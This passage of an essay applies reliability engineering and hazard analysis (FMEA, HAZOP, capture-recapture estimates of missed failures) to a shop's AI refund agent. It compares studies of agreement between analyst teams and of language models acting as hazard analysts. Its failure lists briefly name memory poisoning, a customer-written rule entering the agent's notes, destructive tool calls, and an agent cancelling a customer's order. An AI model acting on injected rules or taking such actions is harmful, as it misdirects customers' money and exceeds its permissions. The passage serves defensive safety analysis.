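Another reply to Khlaaf is that model calls do have measurable error rates. The shop can run the reading call on 1,000 requests and count the mistakes. Even a systematic fault can produce a steady rate. If the call always misreads blurred photographs, the errors will occur about as often as customers send them. But this rate depends on what customers send as well as on the model, so it can change when the inputs change.

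Suppose the reading call makes an error in 1% of messages with a typed order number and 11% of messages with a photograph of one. The shop then starts printing order numbers only on the parcel, and more customers send photographs.

| | Error rate | Share of messages before | Share of messages after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed number | 1% | 90% | 60% |
| Photograph | 11% | 10% | 40% |
| All messages | | 2% errors | 5% errors |

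If nothing else changes, the expected number of critical failures from wrong order numbers rises from 5 to 12.5 per 10,000 calls, even though the shop has changed neither the prompt nor the model.

Changes to the prompt or the model are a more obvious problem. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim holds only for the exact configuration tested. If the prompt, model, tools or workflow change, developers should document the change and retest whatever it affects. Engineers can use handbook factors to adjust a hardware failure rate for a different environment or quality of part, but the shop has no such factor for a reworded instruction.

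Retesting is practical for common errors but not for rare ones. Suppose the shop tests 1,000 calls after a change and finds 20 errors, 5 of which are wrong order numbers. The 95% confidence interval for the error rate is 1.2% to 3.1%, which is precise enough for most purposes. The interval for the share of errors that are wrong order numbers is much wider, from 9% to 49%. If one wrong number in ten belongs to another customer, there is a 59% chance that none of these five does, so the test provides almost no information about β. To show directly that critical failures occur in no more than one call in 2,000, the shop would need about 6,000 test calls with no critical failures, and someone would have to check all of them and repeat the work after the next change.

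The shop can sometimes avoid this by measuring the factors separately. Here, β mostly depends on how many wrong order numbers belong to somebody else. A program can change a digit in each of 10,000 real order numbers and count the matches without calling the model. The result will be only approximate, because the model's mistakes may not resemble random digit changes.

The confidence intervals also assume that errors are independent. Pan and colleagues show how much this assumption can matter, using 479 events in which self-driving cars being tested in California left autonomous mode. Waymo's events per mile seemed to fall by about 2% a month. But the variance of its monthly counts was about twice what a steady random process would produce, and after allowing for this, they could not distinguish the trend from zero. Refund errors could cluster too, for example when a product recall leads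 hundreds of customers to send similar messages. Pan and colleagues also warn against multiplying the reliabilities of agents that share a model.

So the reply holds for common errors, as long as the model, the prompt and the mix of inputs stay the same. For rare and severe failures, Khlaaf's doubts are largely justified. She is also right that an error rate doesn't identify the design mistake. An overall rate of 2% doesn't show that photographs are the problem unless someone counts the errors on photographs separately.

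### An FMEA table without effects

Pan and colleagues are more optimistic than Khlaaf about FMEA and offer their own version for AI systems, called AI-FMEA. It is a table of 12 failure modes, each with typical causes, signs for detecting it, and controls. It also places each failure mode at one or more of four levels: a technical component, the agent's cycle of acting and checking, the agent's conduct, and the network of agents with its governance. The table below shortens four of the entries and adds a last column comparing them with the refund agent's worksheet.

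| AI-FMEA entry | A typical cause | A sign of it | In FMEA terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | New users or policies | More errors on fixed test cases | A cause of value failures |
| Memory poisoning and "zombie memory" | No rule for old or conflicting entries | The agent reuses out-of-date entries | A cause of value failures and commissions |
| Tool or environment failure | Timeouts, changed interfaces | A sudden rise in tool errors | Several failure modes: late, lost, value |
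| Unsafe actions | Too many permissions | Attempts at destructive calls | Commission |

The signs are the most useful part, because many are specific enough to turn into monitors. For example, one sign in the table is contradictions between repeated runs of the same task. Checking for these might have revealed more about the audit system than its timing did.

However, the table has no columns for effects, severity or likelihood, so it gives the analyst no order in which to work. The analyst cannot assign a severity without knowing the effects. The table also has no row for an agent that fails to stop or stops too early, although stopping failures made up about a third of the labels in MAST. Pan and colleagues do mention runaway retries and failed stopping checks in a separate list of failure mechanisms.

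Elsewhere they suggest measuring risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity. They add that most agent failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic, which makes the average hard to estimate. Suppose 99 failures in 100 cost £10 and the other costs £50,000. The true average is about £510, but a sample of 50 failures has a 61% chance of containing none of the expensive ones, in which case the shop would estimate the average at £10. The military formula is safer because the analyst estimates each severity class separately, so a critical class with no recorded failures still shows up as a gap in the evidence.

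The shop could combine the two approaches by taking signs and controls from AI-FMEA, then adding the effect, the severity class and a dated estimate. For the wrong order numbers, the extra entries might look like this:

| Worksheet column | Entry |
|---|---|
| End effect | Another customer receives the refund |
| Severity class | Critical |
| Expected number | 5 in 10,000 calls |
| Basis | Errors counted in 1,000 calls; matches counted in the order records |
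| Conditions | Current model version and prompt; 10% of messages contain a photograph |
| Measure again when | The model or prompt changes, or photographs exceed 15% of messages |

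## Whether separate analysts find the same failures

An analyst can rank a failure only after somebody has put it on the worksheet. A failure can be missing because no guide word covers it, or because a guide word covers it but the analyst still doesn't think of it. For example, SHARD's "omission" covers a checking call that never runs, but an analyst could apply the word to that call, write down only that its output might lack a reason, and move on. The argument that five words cover every failure addresses only gaps in the list of words. Cameron, Mannan and colleagues (2017), in *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition*, call hazard identification the weakest link in risk assessment and warn that neither HAZOP nor FMEA guarantees completeness.

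One way to find out how much analysts miss is to have two teams study the same process separately and compare their lists.

### Two hospital teams

*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) reports a 2009 experiment at two large teaching hospitals in one English health trust. Two multidisciplinary teams each carried out an FMEA of how staff prescribe, give and monitor vancomycin and gentamicin, two antibiotics that need blood tests to keep the dose safe. Of the 70 people invited, 14 took part.

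The teams and a researcher who spent two weeks on the wards described the main steps in the same way, but the teams disagreed about what could go wrong. *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?* (Westgard, 2012) gives the counts.

| | Team 1 | Team 2 | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | About 50 | About 50 | 17 |
| Causes | 21 | 32 | 10 |
| Recommendations | 26 | 39 | 9 |
| Sum of all risk scores | 1,165 | 4,518 | |

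The published overlap of 17% is the 17 shared failures divided by the 100 entries on the two lists. This slightly understates the agreement, because each shared failure counts twice in the 100 but only once in the 17. Each team found about 34% of the other's failures, and the shared ones make up about a fifth of the 83 different failures. The teams disagreed completely about which five failures were most important.

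This is a single comparison, and some of the differences in the findings may come from real differences between the two hospitals. Even so, a hospital with only one of these analyses would have had no sign that a second team could add 33 failures.

### Recorded incidents

Shebl and her colleagues then compared the teams' lists with three years of the trust's incident reports. Of the 22 relevant incidents, 13 (59%, 95% confidence interval 36% to 79%) were of a type that the teams had listed. Of the nine that were not, seven were omitted doses, the most common type of incident in the reports, and two were prescriptions for the wrong route into the body.

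The guide words cover both failures. An omitted dose is an omission, or "failure to operate at a prescribed time" on the hardware list, and a wrong route is a value failure. The teams followed the standard steps of a hospital FMEA, which don't include a fixed list of guide words, so the study can't show whether such a list would have helped. But a team that applied "omission" to the step "give the dose" would very likely notice the omitted dose.

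Incident reports are an imperfect standard too. Shebl and colleagues cite a study in which a hospital's reporting system captured only about 6% of the adverse events found by reading patients' records. A missed dose can leave a gap on the drug chart, so staff may report it more often than an error that leaves no trace.

The teams also rated most failures as far more harmful than did the staff who had reported similar incidents. Part of this gap is expected, because an FMEA team considers the effects a failure could have, while staff file reports after seeing what actually happened.

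### A guide-word method beside an FMEA

In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) ran a similar comparison at a service where pharmacists manage patients taking the blood thinner warfarin. One group used a hospital version of FMEA. The other used the Structured What If Technique (SWIFT), in which a facilitator goes through the process with guide words and prompts, such as "What if the patient list was not obtained?" Each group had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. Both had the same facilitators and worked from the same process diagram.

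The FMEA group listed 72 risks and the SWIFT group 61. Only 16 of the FMEA group's risks had a full match on the SWIFT list, and 14 more had a partial match. The FMEA group gave 12 risks the highest rating and marked them for further analysis. None of these 12 had a full match on the SWIFT list, and seven had no match.

The FMEA group's longer list is no evidence that FMEA is the better method, because the FMEA session lasted six hours and the SWIFT session two. The groups also had different members. Even with its prompts, the SWIFT group missed most of the risks that the FMEA group found. It also identified 33 risks that were not on the FMEA group's list.

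Agreement varied a lot between steps. For measuring how quickly the blood clots, each group listed 5 risks, and 4 of them matched. For scheduling an appointment, the groups listed 5 and 13 risks, and none of them fully matched. A blood test has a definite result, which probably makes its failures easier to name.

### Estimating what both lists miss

The overlap between two teams' lists gives a rough estimate of how many failures neither team found. Suppose two teams analyse the refund agent separately and produce these short, invented lists.

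| Failure | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Refund goes to an old bank account | Yes | Yes |
| Orchestrator repeats a payment after a timeout | Yes | Yes |
| Decision call applies the wrong time limit | Yes | Yes |
| Reading call misses the second item | Yes | |
| Payment goes out before staff approve it | Yes | |
| Retriever returns another country's policy | Yes | |
| Agent cancels the customer's next order | | Yes |
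| Checking call never runs | | Yes |
| Notes contain a rule that a customer wrote | | Yes |

Team B found three of team A's six failures, or half. If it found half of all the failures that exist, then its own six are half of the total, and the total is 12. The teams have found nine between them, so about three are missing from both lists. In general:

estimated total = (failures on list A × failures on list B) / failures on both lists

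Biologists call this *capture–recapture*. They catch some animals, mark them, release them, and later see what share of a second catch carries the mark.

In *Measuring Hazard Identification*, Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006) applied the formula to hazard lists from two companies competing for a British defence contract. Each company analysed its own design for the same equipment, using HAZOP, checklists and experience from earlier projects. Independent safety auditors compared the two lists halfway through the competition and again at the end.

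The next table shows these results alongside those from the two hospital studies. Potts and colleagues counted each partial match as half a match and used a version of the formula adjusted for small samples. The estimate for the antibiotics comes from applying the formula to Westgard's approximate counts.

| Analysis | First list | Second list | On both | Different entries | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
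| Hospital antibiotics | About 50 | About 50 | 17 | 83 | 147 |
| Warfarin service | 72 | 61 | About 23 | About 110 | 190 |
| Defence equipment, halfway | 45 | 33 | 22 | 56 | 68 |
| Defence equipment, end | 40 | 41 | 35 | 46 | 47 |

By these estimates, each health-care team found about a third of the failures in its process, while each defence company had identified more than 85% of the hazards by the end. The companies had full-time safety engineers, and each company's team spent about 350 hours in total on three early safety tasks. A different auditor did the second comparison and may have counted matches more generously, which could explain some of the improvement between the two defence rows.

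The level of detail probably also affects how much analysts agree. The companies listed broad hazards, such as "exposure to excessive noise", while the hospital teams listed specific mistakes staff could make. Caseley and colleagues mention earlier trials of HAZOP by the safety researcher Jouko Suokas, in which agreement between analysts reached 100% for hazards in one case but fell as low as 50% for the events leading up to them. Two teams studying the refund agent would likewise both write "customer receives the wrong amount" but agree much less about how that could happen.

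### Why the estimate is often too low

The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that every failure is equally easy to find. Suppose the refund agent has 20 failures, and eight of them involve employees who pay refunds by hand. Both teams work from a diagram that leaves these employees out, so neither team can find those eight. Each finds six of the remaining 12, with three in common. These counts match the invented example above, so the estimate is still 12. The teams have found nine failures between them, so they believe they have missed three, but they have actually missed 11.

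Something like this happened at the warfarin service. The process diagram covered only what the service controlled. Earlier investigations had identified communication with family doctors and other services as a major problem, but both groups largely left it off their lists. Neither group mentioned hygiene or needle injuries, although the clinics take blood. The FMEA group did discuss whether patients understood their treatment, but set the subject aside because it didn't fit the structure of the session. The estimate of 190 risks doesn't account for any subject that both groups were bound to miss.

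A milder difference in difficulty has the same effect. Suppose each team finds 80% of ten easy failures and 20% of ten hard ones. Each list has ten failures on average, with 6.8 in common, so the estimate is about 15 instead of the true 20. The teams would expect both lists to miss one or two failures, but they would actually miss about seven.

The estimate can also be too high. If one team consists of programmers and the other of customer service staff, each may find 80% of the failures in its own field and 20% of those in the other's. With ten failures in each field, the lists share 3.2 failures on average, and the estimate is about 31 instead of 20. Teams with different backgrounds are still a good idea, because together they find more failures (about 17 of the 20, compared with 13 in the previous case).

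Matching the entries also takes judgement. The two researchers who compared the warfarin lists at first agreed only moderately about which risks were the same (a kappa of 0.48). If two differently worded entries on the refund lists described the same failure, the number of shared failures would rise from three to four and the estimated total would fall from 12 to nine. With lists this short, the estimate is useful mainly when the overlap is small, as a warning that the teams may have missed many failures. A large overlap is weaker evidence that they missed few, because the teams may share the same habits.

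### HAZOP compared with real accidents

Accident reports can be used to check an analysis without a second team. *Evaluation of the Quality of Safety and Risk Analysis* (Suokas, 1988) proposed separate measures for reliability, coverage and validity. Reliability is agreement between analysts. Coverage is the share of the hazards a method is supposed to find that the analysis does find, and validity is the share of the hazards in accident reports that it finds. Caseley and colleagues quote results from Suokas's trials in which HAZOP had 89% coverage and 71% validity.

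The coverage figure is the less demanding of the two. *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, Suokas's dissertation, reports that coverage was measured against the results of other methods. A hazard that every method missed would therefore not lower the figure.

Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, studied 51 incidents from seven Finnish process plants and 18 from a data bank. They assessed whether HAZOP, FMEA or either of two other methods would have identified each contributing factor in an analysis of the whole plant. They judged that 55% of the factors would have been identified overall, with 66% for physical equipment, 49% for human actions, and 33% for management and information.

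Nobody had carried out the analyses being judged, and the people judging them knew how each incident had happened, so hindsight may have made the methods look better than they are. The differences between the groups are more informative. Misdiagnosis of the state of the process, where an operator is wrong about what the plant is doing, was among the hardest factors to identify. An orchestrator has the same problem when it treats a successful payment as failed and repeats it.

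### Language models as analysts

A language model could supply another list cheaply. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama and Gemini each wrote HAZOP worksheets from the same diagram of pipes and instruments. Llama was the cheapest, at about one cent per worksheet. All four had F1 scores above 86% for similarity to a worksheet prepared by experts. The F1 score combines how much of the model's output matches the experts' worksheet with how much of the experts' worksheet the model reproduces.

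But only 19% to 37% of the scenarios made sense as descriptions of what could happen in the plant. A scenario can use nearly the same words as the expert's and still be wrong, for instance by putting the high pressure on the wrong side of a closed valve. Gemini produced the most scenarios, 34.3 per worksheet. Even if 37% of those were valid, fewer than 13 would be usable, and someone would have to identify them.

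The models also mostly proposed procedural safeguards, which depend on people following instructions, and seldom suggested changes to equipment. The equivalent for the refund agent would be a worksheet that lists "tell the model to check carefully" as the safeguard for every failure and never includes an idempotency key.

In *AI-assisted HAZOP* (2025), prepared for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues used more elaborate prompts to analyse a portable system for producing drinking water. They split the work into several steps, gave the model worked examples, and asked system experts to review the results for coverage, accuracy and usefulness. They treat the model as an aid in the early stages of a HAZOP. Expert review can remove bad entries but is less reliable for finding missing ones, because the experts may have the same blind spots as any other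 team.

Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry*, had general-purpose models produce an FMEA from diagrams of car systems. The models identified signals and classified components with 92% accuracy and rated severity, occurrence and detection with 70% to 90% accuracy, measured against expert-approved answers. Poorly drawn diagrams made the results noticeably worse, and the models could not reliably devise new ways to detect a failure. Having a model read the parts off a diagram saves time, but the hospital teams had no trouble with that step. High accuracy on the ratings is hard to interpret when two human teams can produce totals that differ almost fourfold.

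GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the HAZOP results may understate what current models can do. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on hazard analyses from the car industry. Each case consisted of a driving situation and a malfunction, which was always an unintended drive force. The model had to describe the hazard and the people at risk, then rate the risk.

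With three solved examples in the prompt, the models named the people at risk almost perfectly. They did much worse at explaining how the malfunction leads to a dangerous event in that particular situation, and the best score on this task was 0.20 out of 1. Wu and colleagues call the models' hazard descriptions plausible, but a plausible description can still score low if it leaves out the detail that makes the situation dangerous.

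The models were also poor at assigning the safety level that decides how strict the later engineering must be. The best average F1 score across the levels was 0.261 out of 1. The models rated 14.9% of the hazards that needed special safety measures as needing none, and this serious mistake rose to 41.0% when they were asked to write out their reasoning first.

Wu and colleagues supplied the malfunction in every case, so their test doesn't measure how many a model would miss if it had to find them itself. Tetteh and colleagues ran their analysis tool on its own design using Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4, but they counted how many of their own principles appeared in the result. Neither test shows whether a current model finds failures that a competent team overlooks.

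### Combining lists for an agent system

The shop should have at least two people or teams analyse the refund agent separately. Each should draw its own diagram first, because a shared diagram would give them all the same omissions. One of the analyses should involve somebody from customer service.

This needn't take much staff time. Westgard quotes an average of 96 hours for an FMEA in health care, based on eight people in eight meetings of an hour and a half. A small team could have three people each spend an afternoon alone with the guide words and then meet once to merge their lists, much as the computer vision analysts did.

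When merging entries, the shop should keep every valid one, including those that only one person found, and should not treat agreement as a sign of importance. At the warfarin service, keeping only full matches would have discarded all 12 risks that the FMEA group had rated highest and marked for further analysis.

Analysts can include a language model's list with their own, with some precautions. They should finish their own lists before reading the model's, or they may stop looking where the model stopped. They must also remove invalid entries before using the capture–recapture formula, because these inflate the estimate. Suppose a team lists 20 failures and a model lists 40, but only 12 of the model's entries are valid, and 8 of those 12 are also on the team's list. The estimated total is 100 with all 40 entries and 30 with only the valid ones.

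Two runs of the same model will tend to overlook the same things, so they don't count as independent analysts. For the same reason, the analyst shouldn't be the model that makes the refund decisions. A run that can see an earlier analysis is even less independent, and Tetteh and colleagues' tool listed such leakage between sessions among its own hazards.

The shop then needs to check the merged worksheet against how the system has behaved. It can go through last year's complaints and count how many describe a failure already on the worksheet. Since few customers complain about a double refund, staff should also read a random sample of cases in which nobody complained.

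Injected faults can fill some of the remaining gaps if someone who hasn't seen the worksheet chooses them. An analyst who picks the faults from the worksheet will mostly confirm what is already there. Suppose 25 injected faults lead to ten different harmful outcomes, and the worksheet contains seven of them. The shop should add the other three and find out why each was missing. If the faulty part was not on the diagram, the analysts need a better diagram. If no guide word led to the failure, the shop needs another word. If the part and the word were both there but nobody made the connection, the shop should have another person go through the same prompts.
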